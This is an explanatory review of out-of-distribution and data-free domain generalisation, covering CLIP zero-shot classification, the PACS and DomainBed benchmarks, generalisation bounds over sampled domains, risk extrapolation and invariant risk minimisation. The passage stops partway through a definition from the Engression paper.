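# Out-of-distribution generalisation without training data: data-free extrapolation methods and their limits

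## What does it mean to generalise without training data?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning model to work on data unlike any in its training set. A model trained on scans from one hospital's machine may fail on scans from another's, and a driving system trained in clear weather may fail in snow. Researchers usually respond by collecting more data, or more varied data. Since about 2021, some have asked what to do when they cannot get the training data for a task. In place of those data, they use models that other people trained, written descriptions, an image generator, or a program that produces examples.

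Suppose someone needs a classifier that decides whether a pencil sketch shows a dog or a horse, but can't train it on any images, whether sketches, photographs or paintings. They have only the two class names and whatever other people's models already contain about dogs and horses. This example is close to the field's actual practice. Much of this work uses PACS, a test set with seven classes, including dogs and horses, and four kinds of image, including sketches.

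### Distributions, domains and shift

A distribution, usually written $P(X,Y)$, assigns a probability to every possible pair of an input and a label, such as a picture and the word "dog" or "horse". Standard supervised learning assumes that the training examples and the later test cases come from the same distribution. A domain is a set of data produced under shared conditions, and the formal literature gives each domain its own distribution (e.g. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*). Photographs of animals are one domain and sketches of animals another. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) applies the same definition to data from phones. A source domain is available for training, and the target domain is the one on which the model will have to work.

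Distribution shift is any difference between the source and target distributions. In most image benchmarks, the pictures change but the relationship between picture and label does not, so a pencil drawing of a horse is still labelled a horse. In Colored MNIST, a synthetic set of red and blue handwritten digits, that relationship changes. Colour has a correlation of 0.9 with the label in one domain and 0.1 in another, so a model that relies on colour will do well in the first and badly in the second. Without target data, nobody can check which kind of shift the model will face. Training therefore has to rely on an assumption that something stays constant across domains, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say outright that such assumptions are untestable. For the dogs and horses, a natural assumption is that the outline of the neck and legs determines the label in every style of drawing.

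The support of a distribution is the region of inputs to which it gives positive probability. Photographs of horses have texture, shadow and background nearly everywhere, so a drawing made of a few black lines on white paper is, for practical purposes, outside their support. Extrapolation is prediction outside the support of the training data, and interpolation is prediction within it.

A geometric definition of interpolation and extrapolation leads to a very different conclusion. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) counts a new sample as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training samples, meaning that it is a weighted average of them. The paper cites a 1988 theorem about $N$ points scattered evenly through a ball of $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that the next point falls inside the hull tends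 to 1 if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ falls short of it. At 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion points. A photograph from ImageNet, a large labelled collection that has long been the standard test in computer vision, has 150,528 dimensions at the size the paper used. Even with learned features in place of pixels, the share of new samples inside the hull drops quickly as features are added. With a million training photographs and 10 randomly chosen features from a pretrained network, 90% of ImageNet test photographs fell inside the hull; with 30 features, 1% did. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) uses the same definition and explains that samples tend to fall outside the hull because, in high dimensions, volume concentrates near the boundary of a shape.

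By that standard, an ordinary new photograph of a dog is as much an extrapolation as a sketch of one, yet classifiers handle the photograph well. The hull of individual images is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The idea is more useful when applied to whole domains. Li, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Finite Data*, describe most earlier ways of making new domains as interpolation, because they produce blends of existing domains, such as half photograph and half painting. They reserve extrapolation for domains that no such blend would yield. "Extrapolation" can therefore usefully mean either predicting outside the support or constructing domains that are not mixtures of the available ones.

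### What training would minimise if it could

Talk of unseen domains needs some assumption about where domains come from. The common one is a meta-distribution, written $\mu$: a distribution over domains, from which photographs, cartoons and sketches are separate draws. Li and colleagues (2024) define the error of a classifier $f$ as

$$\mathcal{L}^{\mu}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

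In words: draw a domain, draw a labelled picture from that domain, score the classifier's answer with a loss function $\ell$, and average over all such draws. Nobody can compute this quantity, since nobody can sample from $\mu$ at will. Ordinary training puts a computable average in its place,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

taken over the $n$ examples at hand. The name for this is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Given several source domains, ERM pools all their examples and ignores which domain each one came from. It sounds naive, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found it very hard to beat, and it has been the standard baseline since.

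Without training data, the sum over training examples has no terms. A data-free method must either supply those terms, for example with synthetic images, or produce the classifier another way.

### Why the data are missing

Frikha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Data-Free Domain Generalization*, describe several reasons why training data may be unavailable. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts access to data that could identify a person, which affects hospitals that want a model robust to differences between MRI scanners. Manufacturers keep production images, such as pictures of defects in gas turbines, private for fear that competitors will reverse-engineer the process. Some datasets are too big to store and transfer cheaply, and others have been lost or deleted by their owners. Deletion also rules out federated learning, in which each owner trains on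 its own data and shares only model updates, because the data must be available during training. A model trained before the deletion may still exist.

Other data never existed in quantity. Li and colleagues (2024) mention data from the deep sea and space. *Zero-Shot Domain Generalisation via Prompt-Driven Feature Refinement* (Qiao, Zhao and colleagues) gives the example of conservationists who want to detect animals in remote habitats, where photographing them first would take time and money and disturb the wildlife. Sketches are a less extreme case. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PACS, argues that enough photographs exist to cover almost any photographic task, but that enough examples of a given art style to train a good model may not exist.

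It is also unclear which source domains are worth collecting if the target could be anything, as *PromptStyler* (Cho, Nam et al., 2023) points out.

People have different resources in each of these situations. A hospital that cannot share its scans can perhaps share a model, while a team preparing for an unexplored stretch of seabed has only a description of what it hopes to recognise.

### What each setting may use

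The literature divides the problem by which data the developer can use before deployment. In domain adaptation, the developer has labelled source data and some target data, usually unlabelled, and adapts the model to that one target. In domain generalisation, the developer has no target data. *Domain Generalization* (2021), a survey, notes that most research assumes several source domains; the single-source version assumes only one. In source-free adaptation, the developer has target data and a model trained on the source data, but not the source data itself.

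Two further settings have neither source nor target data, and both go by the name "data-free domain generalisation".

| Setting | Source data | Target data | Models already trained on the source domains | Task description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain adaptation | yes | yes, usually unlabelled | not needed | yes |
| Domain generalisation | several domains | no | not needed | yes |
| Single-source generalisation | one domain | no | not needed | yes |
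| Source-free adaptation | no | yes, unlabelled | usually yes | yes |
| Data-free, trained models only (Frikha and colleagues) | no | no | yes, one per source domain | yes |
| Data-free, task description only (Li and colleagues (2024)) | no | no | no | yes |

In the sense of Frikha and colleagues, the person with the dogs and horses receives three classifiers, one trained on photographs, one on paintings and one on cartoons, and has to combine them into a single classifier that works on sketches. Nobody trained the three with this use in mind. Work on this setting has continued as model merging, which combines the weights of several networks into one network. *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging* (2026) assumes one network per source domain, each fine-tuned from the same starting network, and no access to their training data. *Domain-Adaptive Model Merging Across Disconnected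 Modes* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where privacy prevents anyone from pooling the data.

In the sense of Li and colleagues (2024), the same person receives only the words "dog" and "horse" and perhaps a definition of each. Cho and colleagues had described this situation a year earlier as source-free domain generalisation, the name that papers on vision-language models mostly use. The two nouns provide far less information than the three trained classifiers, which retain a good deal about their lost training pictures, so almost everything has to come from general-purpose models.

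"Source-free" also covers more than one setting. The survey *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) splits source-free adaptation into a version where a model trained on the source domain is available and a stricter version where only a general-purpose pretrained model is available. Both allow images from the target domain, which source-free domain generalisation does not.

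### Pretraining, CLIP and zero-shot classification

Pretraining means training a model on a large general collection before applying it to a particular task. Nearly every method in this field starts from a pretrained model, even conventional ones such as the ERM baseline on PACS, which starts from a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Methods that work from text usually start from CLIP, an OpenAI model introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021).

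CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length, and training places both in one shared space. For training material the team collected 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet, searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries and keeping up to 20,000 pairs per query. Each training step took a batch of $N=32{,}768$ pairs. Of the $N\times N$ ways to combine an image with a text in the batch, $N$ are real pairs, and training pushes the similarity of those up and the similarity of all the others down. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If $v_i$ and $t_i$ are the image and text vectors of pair $i$, scaled to length one, the loss from the image side is

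$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i^{\top}t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i^{\top}t_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, controls how sharply small differences in similarity count. A matching term asks the same question from the text side (given this text, which image?), and the total is the average of the two.

Zero-shot classification reuses this machinery with no further training. For the dogs and horses it goes like this:

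1. Write a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a horse".
2. Run both sentences through the text encoder to get one vector per class.
3. Run the picture through the image encoder.
4. Choose the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the picture's vector.

Small differences in similarity are enough to determine the label. CLIP's training allowed the temperature to multiply similarities by at most 100. At that setting, if a sketch had a similarity of, say, 0.28 to the horse sentence and 0.25 to the dog sentence, CLIP would assign a probability of about 95% to the horse.

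Radford and colleagues describe the procedure as a linear classifier whose weights come from the text encoder. Text-based substitutes for data exploit the fact that a vector made from words can replace one learned from labelled pictures.

The wording of the prompt affects accuracy. Single-word captions were rare in the training collection, and "crane" on its own could be a bird or a machine. Putting the class name into "a photo of a ..." raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare name, and averaging the text vectors of 80 different phrasings added another 3.5 points. A prompt can also name the domain, as in "a satellite photo of a ..." for satellite pictures.

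With such prompts, CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet without training on any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled examples, matching ResNet-50, an earlier standard network trained on all of them. It did poorly on more specialised tasks, such as classifying satellite images, detecting tumours in lymph nodes, recognising German traffic signs and counting objects. On most of the datasets tested, it scored 10 to 25 points below a classifier trained on CLIP's image features with labelled examples. The method is therefore weakest in some of the areas, such as medicine, where there is most reason to do without training data.

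The meaning of "zero-shot" has also shifted. In computer vision it used to refer to object categories absent from training. Radford and colleagues use it for datasets absent from training, whatever the categories, and a CLIP model that classifies dogs "zero-shot" was certainly trained on captioned pictures of dogs. "Zero-shot domain generalisation" now has more than one meaning too. Qiao and colleagues use it to mean no source data, no target data and no training of any kind, because their method only selects which components of CLIP's vectors to compare. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Domain Generalization via Domain Prompt Learning*, adjust a small part of the text prompt to each unlabelled test picture as it arrives. This uses target data, so their method is closer to source-free adaptation than its name suggests, and its scores can't be fairly compared with those of Qiao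 and colleagues.

### The benchmarks and the protocol

Most of the evidence comes from five image datasets. The image counts are from DomainBed, the software suite that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released to compare methods under the same conditions.

| Benchmark | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 4: photos, art paintings, cartoons, sketches | 7 | 9,991 |
| VLCS | 4: photographs from four older collections | 5 | 10,729 |
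| OfficeHome | 4: art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photos | 65 | 15,588 |
| Terra Incognita | 4: wildlife cameras at four locations | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | 6: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photos, sketches | 345 | 586,575 |

The standard test is leave-one-domain-out, in which the researcher hides one domain, trains on the rest, measures accuracy on the hidden one, and repeats this for each domain. On PACS, by the image counts in *Fuse and Attend* (2022), hiding the sketches leaves 6,062 photographs, paintings and cartoons for training and 3,929 sketches for testing. The published figure is normally the average across domains, which can conceal large differences between them. In DomainBed's runs, ERM averaged 85.7% on PACS, but scored 97.8% on photographs, 88.1% on paintings, 79.1% on sketches and 78.0% on cartoons.

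A single-source test trains a model on one domain and measures its accuracy on the others. Li and colleagues (2024) evaluate the description-only setting, which has no training domain, by testing on every domain in the benchmark. Their average can be compared with a leave-one-domain-out average because each domain is an unseen target in both, although the conventional method trains on three real domains.

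Researchers have questioned whether these are sensible tests. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect a few labelled cartoons, and they suggest scans from different hospitals or driving in different cities as better problems. The domains in VLCS are all photographs, and Li and colleagues (2017) found the differences between them small enough that a simple baseline did surprisingly well. Terra Incognita, in which the camera's location changes but the animals do not, is the closest of the five to a shift that someone in the field would face.

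Li and colleagues (2024) report that zero-shot CLIP, with one of its mid-sized image encoders, gets 96.2% on PACS, 80.1% on VLCS, 83.0% on OfficeHome and 58.5% on DomainNet. When they trained a network with ERM on three real PACS domains at a time, it got 84.4%. The two networks differ in design and especially in pretraining, so the gap does not show that class names are more useful than training images. But a method that builds on CLIP and needs only class names has to improve on the zero-shot scores, since CLIP already reaches them with class names alone.

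"Data-free" means that nobody collects data for the task, but the pretrained models involved were trained on vast amounts of data, such as the 400 million image-text pairs used for CLIP. In the description-only experiments of Li and colleagues (2024), the classifier starts from ImageNet training and learns from pictures that Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator, produced from prompts by the language model GPT-4. Cho and colleagues rely on this prior training openly, arguing that a large pretrained model may already have been trained on a great variety of domains and can serve as a proxy for the source domains that nobody collected. If those domains included pencil sketches of horses, a test on sketches is out-of-distribution for the small classifier trained on top of the large model, but quite possibly not for the large model itself.

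## Why is a handful of training domains not enough?

A model trained on PACS without the sketches sees about 6,000 pictures but only three styles. The sample size that matters most for predicting how it will do on a fourth style is the number of styles. *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2011) formalised both this idea and the problem of domain generalisation.

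### Sampling domains, then examples

Their model first draws $n$ domains independently from the meta-distribution $\mu$, then draws $m$ labelled examples from each. The target domain is one more independent draw from $\mu$. In a later journal version, *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) credit this two-stage scheme to Baxter (1997, 2000).

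Their motivating case was flow cytometry, a technique that measures the properties of individual cells in a blood sample. Pathologists have to separate one cell type from the rest by hand, and the measurements vary between patients, so each patient is a domain. One patient supplies between 10,000 and 100,000 cells. Blanchard and colleagues trained on 10 patients, keeping only 1,000 cells from each to save time, and tested on 25 others. Their method misclassified 2.29% of the new patients' cells, and simple pooling misclassified 2.32%. (Their classifier also used the new patient's unlabelled cells, which most later methods do without.)

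More cells from the same 10 patients can't replace more patients, and a short calculation shows why. Take a fixed classifier and estimate its error over all of $\mu$ by averaging its errors on the sample. The variance of that estimate is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{mn}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the classifier's true error from one domain to another, and $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the loss within a domain. Increasing $m$ shrinks only the second term. Suppose the true error averages 15% and varies between domains with a standard deviation of 10 points. With three domains and unlimited pictures, the estimate has a standard error of 5.8 points. Cutting the supply to 1,000 pictures per domain raises that by less than a tenth of a point. Halving it takes 12 domains.

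This applies to a single classifier chosen in advance. Training chooses from a huge number of classifiers, so it can pick one that happens to suit the sampled domains. Blanchard and colleagues bounded the gap between training error and true error for every classifier in their class at once. Some terms in their bound shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ and do not depend on $m$.

### A bound for invented domains

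Li and colleagues (2024) used this framework to justify data-free generalisation. If nobody can sample from $\mu$, they argue, one can sample from a substitute $\mu'$, which in their case consists of a language model that proposes domains and an image generator that draws them. Their Theorem 1 holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$ for every classifier $f$ in a class $\mathcal{F}$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\mu}(f)\;\le\;\hat{\mathcal{L}}^{\mu'}(f)+\epsilon+2\,\big[\mathcal{R}_{mn}(\mathcal{F})+\mathcal{R}_{n}(\mathcal{F})\big]+3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)\,/\,(2mn)}+3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)\,/\,n}$$

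On the left is the true error, averaged over real domains. The terms on the right are:

- $\hat{\mathcal{L}}^{\mu'}(f)$, the average error on the $mn$ generated examples, which anyone can compute.
- $\mathcal{R}_{mn}(\mathcal{F})$, the Rademacher complexity of the class, a measure of how well its classifiers can fit pure noise. To compute it, flip a fair coin $\sigma_i=\pm1$ for each example, find the classifier whose losses line up best with the coin flips, and average over many rounds of flipping: $\mathbb{E}_\sigma\big[\sup_{f}\frac{1}{mn}\sum_i\sigma_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)\big]$.
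- $\mathcal{R}_{n}(\mathcal{F})$, the same quantity with only one example from each domain. It measures how easily the class can overfit to the particular domains in the sample.
- The two square roots, which allow for an unlucky draw of examples and an unlucky draw of domains.
- $\epsilon$, an upper limit on the distance between the real and the substitute meta-distribution. To find that distance, take each classifier in the class, compare its average error under $\mu$ with its average error under $\mu'$, and keep the largest difference.

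The proof has three steps. The first compares the error on the generated examples with the true error on the same $n$ domains, which gives the terms with $mn$. The second compares those $n$ domains with the whole of $\mu'$. Swapping one domain for another changes the average by at most $1/n$, and a standard inequality then gives the terms with $n$ alone. The third replaces $\mu'$ with $\mu$, which adds at most $\epsilon$ to the bound.

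With $\delta=0.05$, the bound holds with 90% confidence, and $\ln(2/\delta)$ is about 3.69. For three domains of 1,000 examples each, the first square-root term is 0.07 and the second is 3.3. An error rate can't exceed 1, so a bound above 3 guarantees nothing. A million examples per domain would reduce the first term to 0.002 but leave the second unchanged.

| Domains $n$ | Last square-root term, as printed | The same term with $2n$ under the root |
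|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.33 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 3,320 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The right-hand column is there because the printed theorem is looser than its proof. Apart from $\epsilon$, the inequality comes from Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), *Finding lost DG*, which has $2n$ under the last root. The appendix of Li and colleagues (2024) also derives $2n$. The tighter form needs about 1,660 domains to bring the term to 0.1, and the printed form needs about 3,300. No image benchmark has close to either number of domains. The substitute is attractive because a language model can list a thousand domains in an afternoon.

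### Where the argument is weak

Training on three domains can work even when the bound is above 1. ERM gets about 85% accuracy on PACS with three training styles, and the theorem does not explain why. Likewise, a smaller bound does not imply a better classifier. Li and colleagues (2024) argue that with enough generated domains the shrinking terms will make up for $\epsilon$, but this compares two guarantees, and either classifier could have the lower actual error.

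The table also leaves out the complexity terms, which can be large. If a network is flexible enough to produce any pattern of right and wrong answers on the sampled examples, its Rademacher complexity is 1/2. Each complexity term is then 1, and the bound is useless however many domains there are. A useful bound requires restricting the class of models, for instance to linear classifiers with limited weights, whose complexity falls roughly as one over the square root of the sample size.

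Li, Gouk and Hospedales mainly studied complexity. They trained linear classifiers on features from a pretrained network, varied how strongly they penalised large weights, and repeated this on six benchmarks. The penalty that worked best on unseen domains was always stronger, giving a simpler classifier, than the one that worked best on new pictures from familiar domains. Choosing the penalty by holding out a whole training domain, instead of a random portion of each, also helped. With the larger of their two networks, this raised accuracy from 70.6% to 74.3% on PACS and from 38.8% to 45.4% on the wildlife cameras of Terra Incognita, though it made no real difference on VLCS. This is decent evidence that treating the domain as the unit of sampling helps in practice, even where the bound is too loose to use.

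The most serious weakness is $\epsilon$, the gap between imagined and real domains. Li and colleagues (2024) assume that $\epsilon$ is small but do not measure it, and generating more samples does not reduce it. Measuring it would require draws from the real $\mu$, and an estimate of $\epsilon$ from three real domains would be no more precise than an estimate of the error itself from those domains.

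The definition of $\epsilon$ also gives reason to expect it to be large. Suppose generated pictures carry some trace that a network can detect, such as an unnatural smoothness. A flexible class then contains a classifier that answers correctly when the trace is present and wrongly when it is absent. Its error is near 0 on generated domains and near 1 on real ones, so $\epsilon$ is near 1. The definition takes the worst case over the whole class, so this classifier counts even though nobody would set out to train it. A version that compared only the errors of the trained classifier could have a much smaller $\epsilon$, but checking it would again require real test domains.

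The theorem also requires independently drawn domains. Li and colleagues (2024) ask the language model for the most plausible domains, one class at a time. The resulting list favours common settings over rare ones, and each entry depends on those before it. The list may still make good training material, but a thousand variations on a few themes do not count as a thousand independent domains under the theorem.

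### How many domains does any method need?

Showing that a handful of domains is too few requires a lower bound that applies to every learning method. An upper bound cannot show this, because a better proof might lower it. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) prove both upper and lower bounds in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*

The only assumption is that some classifier in the class has a tolerable error, say below 30%, on every domain. The goal is to find a classifier whose error stays below a threshold $\tau$ on nearly all domains. This is more demanding than a low average error, because a classifier with an average error of 25% could be perfect on three quarters of the domains and always wrong on the rest.

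The number of domains needed depends on the domain shattering dimension, $d$. A classifier is good on a domain if its error there is below $\tau-\alpha$, for some margin $\alpha$, and bad if its error is above $\tau$. A set of domains is shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two parts, the class contains a classifier that is good on the first part and bad on the second. For example, photographs and sketches form a shattered pair if the class contains a classifier that is good on both, one that is good on photographs and bad on sketches, one that is bad on photographs and good on sketches, and one that is bad on both. The dimension $d$ is the size of the largest shattered set.

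Their method chooses the classifier with the smallest worst-case error across the $n$ training domains. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new domains on which its error exceeds $\tau$ is at most of order

$$\frac{d\log^2 n+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The lower bound is of order $(d+\log(1/\delta))/n$, for a slightly stricter threshold and a slightly enlarged family of domains. Its proof uses $d$ rare domains, each with two possible versions, and no classifier can handle both. A learner that has not sampled a domain can only guess which version it will meet.

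Whether a handful of training domains is enough depends on how varied the domains are. If they all resemble one another closely enough in the errors that classifiers make on them, $d$ is 1 and a few domains may be enough. If $d$ is much larger than $n$, there are meta-distributions on which every method fails for a substantial share of new domains, however many examples it has from the training domains. The bounds leave out constant factors and nobody has measured $d$ for PACS, so they can't be used to calculate how many styles would be enough for that dataset.

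### Extrapolating from the domains at hand

Another response is to keep the few real domains and make more use of the differences between them. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues proposed this in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. They assumed that test domains differ from the training domains in the same ways that the training domains differ from one another, but by more.

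Write $R_e$ for the risk, or average loss, on training domain $e$. An earlier method, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the worst risk over all mixtures of the training domains. A mixture has weights $\lambda_e$ that are at least zero and add up to 1, so the worst mixture is always just the worst single domain. Risk extrapolation, or REx, keeps the sum at 1 but lets weights fall to a negative minimum $\lambda_{\min}$:

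$$\max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\;\lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}\;\sum_{e=1}^{n}\lambda_e R_e=(1-n\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^{n}R_e$$

Suppose a classifier has risks of 0.1 and 0.3 on two domains, and the minimum weight is $-1$. The worst case puts weight $-1$ on the easier domain and 2 on the harder one, which gives $-0.1+0.6=0.5$. A second classifier with a risk of 0.22 on both domains has a worst case of 0.22. ERM selects the first classifier because its average risk is lower, at 0.20 (assuming equal amounts of data), while REx selects the second because its worst case is lower.

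Risk is linear in the data distribution, so the weights also define an imaginary domain, $2P_2-P_1$, whose risk is the 0.5 above. It lies one step beyond $P_2$ in the direction away from $P_1$. Such a domain may be impossible. If a kind of picture has probability 0.5 in the first domain and 0.2 in the second, its probability in the imaginary one is $-0.1$.

In practice, a simpler objective gives smoother optimisation. As written out in *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022), it adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

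$$\sum_{e=1}^{n}R_e+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_n)$$

This version is called V-REx. In the example, the variances are 0.01 and 0, so the even classifier scores better once $\beta$ exceeds 4. On Colored MNIST, a strong penalty made the network rely on the digit's shape instead of its colour. Its training risks rose, because colour was the better predictor in the training domains, but its performance became more consistent across domains.

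REx can only extrapolate along directions in which the training domains already differ. Three domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, span a plane, so no weighted combination of them will match sketches if sketches differ from photographs in some way that paintings and cartoons do not. REx also can't distinguish a domain that the model has not learned well from one whose labels are noisy, so it may make predictions equally bad everywhere. Li, Gouk and Hospedales point out that equal risks on three domains do not imply equal risks on the next one, because a small variance in the sample need not mean a small variance in the population.

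The benchmark results are mixed. In the DomainBed comparison that Li and colleagues (2024) reproduce, ERM averages 67.6% over four datasets and V-REx 65.3%. Most of that deficit comes from DomainNet, where V-REx scored 30.1% against ERM's 40.9%. On PACS, V-REx led by 87.2% to 85.5%. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that penalties of this kind disappoint because they may raise the training error so much that the model ends up worse on both familiar and unfamiliar domains, even though they narrowed the performance gap between the two on most problems.

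### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses the training domains to find out which features to rely on. It looks for a representation of the input, $\Phi(x)$, such that the same classifier on top of it is optimal in every training domain. For the dogs and horses, the hope is that $\Phi$ keeps the outline of the animal and discards the grass behind it.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when invariant risk minimization (IRM) succeeds in a simple model. Each input combines invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every domain, with $d_e$ environmental features, whose relation to the label changes. If the input is a linear function of these features and the learner has infinitely many examples from each domain, IRM finds the best invariant predictor when the number of domains exceeds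 $d_e$. Otherwise it relies on environmental features.

A weighted combination of environmental features can pass as invariant under IRM only if it looks equally informative in every training domain. Each domain imposes one equation on the $d_e$ weights, so a solution generally exists when there are no more domains than weights. By this rough count, if backgrounds, textures and lighting together amount to 100 dimensions, IRM needs 101 domains, and PACS offers three. With too few domains, there is even a predictor that uses only environmental features and has a lower training risk than the best invariant one.

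The results for non-linear inputs are worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can come very close to satisfying the IRM objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal predictor on the training domains, yet act like an ERM predictor on sufficiently different domains. If the environmental features reverse their relation to the label, its accuracy is close to zero. Training might not find such a predictor, but the objective does not steer training away from it. Similar results hold for REx's variance penalty.

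Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version of IRM can miss the invariance and generalise worse than ERM, even on very simple problems close to the ones that motivated IRM. They also found that it is very sensitive to which examples are in the sample. On the four DomainBed datasets, IRM averaged 65.1%, again below ERM.

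### What no algorithm can get around

All the positive results so far assume that the target domain is drawn at random from the same distribution as the training domains. Without that assumption, success is much harder to guarantee. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) studied a learner with labelled source data and unlabelled target data, which is more than domain generalisation allows. They considered three common assumptions: that the same input has the same label probabilities in both domains, that the unlabelled inputs of the two domains are similar, and that some classifier in the hypothesis class does well on both. They showed that if either the second or the third assumption is dropped, the remaining two do not guarantee success for any algorithm.

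Two worlds could have the same labelled photographs and the same unlabelled sketches, but in one the sketches have the labels we would expect, and in the other "dog" and "horse" are swapped for sketches only. A flexible enough model class contains a perfect classifier for each world. But the learner receives identical data in both, so it produces the same classifier. That classifier's error rates on sketches in the two worlds add up to 1, so in at least one world it gets half or more of the sketches wrong. We can reject the second world because we know what drawings of horses look like, but that knowledge comes from outside the data. Data-free methods need outside knowledge of this kind, and they take it from pretrained models.

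### When pooling is the wrong thing to do

ERM has done well in these comparisons, but pooling the domains can select the wrong classifier for anyone who cares about the worst case. Dwork and colleagues give a small example in which one classifier has an error of 0.3 on every domain, while another has an error of 0 on half the domains and 0.5 on the other half. Pooling selects the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25, and more data of either kind would not change that.

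Pooling can also be suboptimal on average. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, study cases in which the right label for the same input depends on the domain. They compare pooling with a classifier that also receives some information about the domain, such as a description. Suppose that, given this information, the probability of the most likely label always exceeds that of the runner-up by at least $\gamma$, and that the best label for the same input differs between two randomly drawn descriptions with probability at least $\rho$. Then the best pooled classifier's error is at least $\gamma\rho/2$ higher than the best informed classifier's. For $\gamma = 0.4$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the difference is at least 6 percentage points.

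They tested this on sentences that different annotators had rated for sentiment, treating each annotator as a domain. Pooling reached 49.1% accuracy, and adding the annotator's demographic profile raised it to 90.5%. On Amazon reviews by people absent from the training data, adding 20 other reviews by the same person raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.4%.

If one classifier is optimal in every domain, the theoretical advantage disappears. PACS is close to this case, since a picture of a horse has the same label in any style. Zhu and colleagues added short descriptions such as "a pencil sketch" to the image features and trained a linear classifier on the combination. With a small network from the DINOv2 family, which learned its features from images without labels, accuracy rose from 87.6% to 89.0%. With a large CLIP model, it was 98.6% both with and without the description.

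## When can any prediction be carried beyond the data?

Suppose a clinic measures the effects of two drugs, each taken on its own. Let $f(x_1,x_2)$ be the effect, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 if the patient takes that drug and 0 if not. The clinic finds $f(0,0)=0$, $f(1,0)=2$ and $f(0,1)=3$. No patient has taken both drugs. If $f$ is additive, meaning that each drug contributes the same amount whether or not the patient takes the other, then $f(1,1)=5$. But the function $2x_1+3x_2+c\,x_1x_2$ fits all three measurements for any $c$ and gives $f(1,1)=5+c$, so if the drugs can interact, the measurements are consistent with any value of $f(1,1)$.

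| Assumption about the two drugs | $f(1,1)$ |
|---|---|
| The effects add | 5 |
| Only the stronger effect counts | 3 |
| The squares of the effects add | about 3.6 |
| The quantity $1+f$ multiplies | 11 |

More patients would make the three measured values more precise, but would give no reason to prefer one row of the table over another. The bounds in the previous section, which depend on the number of domains, avoid this problem by assuming that the target domain comes from the same meta-distribution as the training domains.

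Functions of a single variable have the same problem. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares the sine function with its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial on the interval from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. The two never differ by more than 0.007 there, less than the noise in many measurements, but at $2\pi$ the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. For any finite training window, infinitely many processes agree within it to any chosen tolerance and differ by any amount outside it. When noise dominates, no test on data from the window can tell them apart.

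*First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) proves that if the target distribution reaches outside the support of the source distribution, and a mild technical condition holds, there are two small neural networks that agree perfectly on the source and behave very differently on the target. Extrapolation therefore needs an assumption about structure.

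Some assumptions leave more open than others. Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, measure this with the extrapolation uncertainty of a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$:

$$\mathcal{U}_{\mathcal{F}}(\delta)=\sup_{x'\,:\,d(x',\mathcal{X})\le\delta}\;\;\sup_{f,f'\in\mathcal{F},\;f=f'\text{ on }\mathcal{X}}|f(x')-f'(x')|$$

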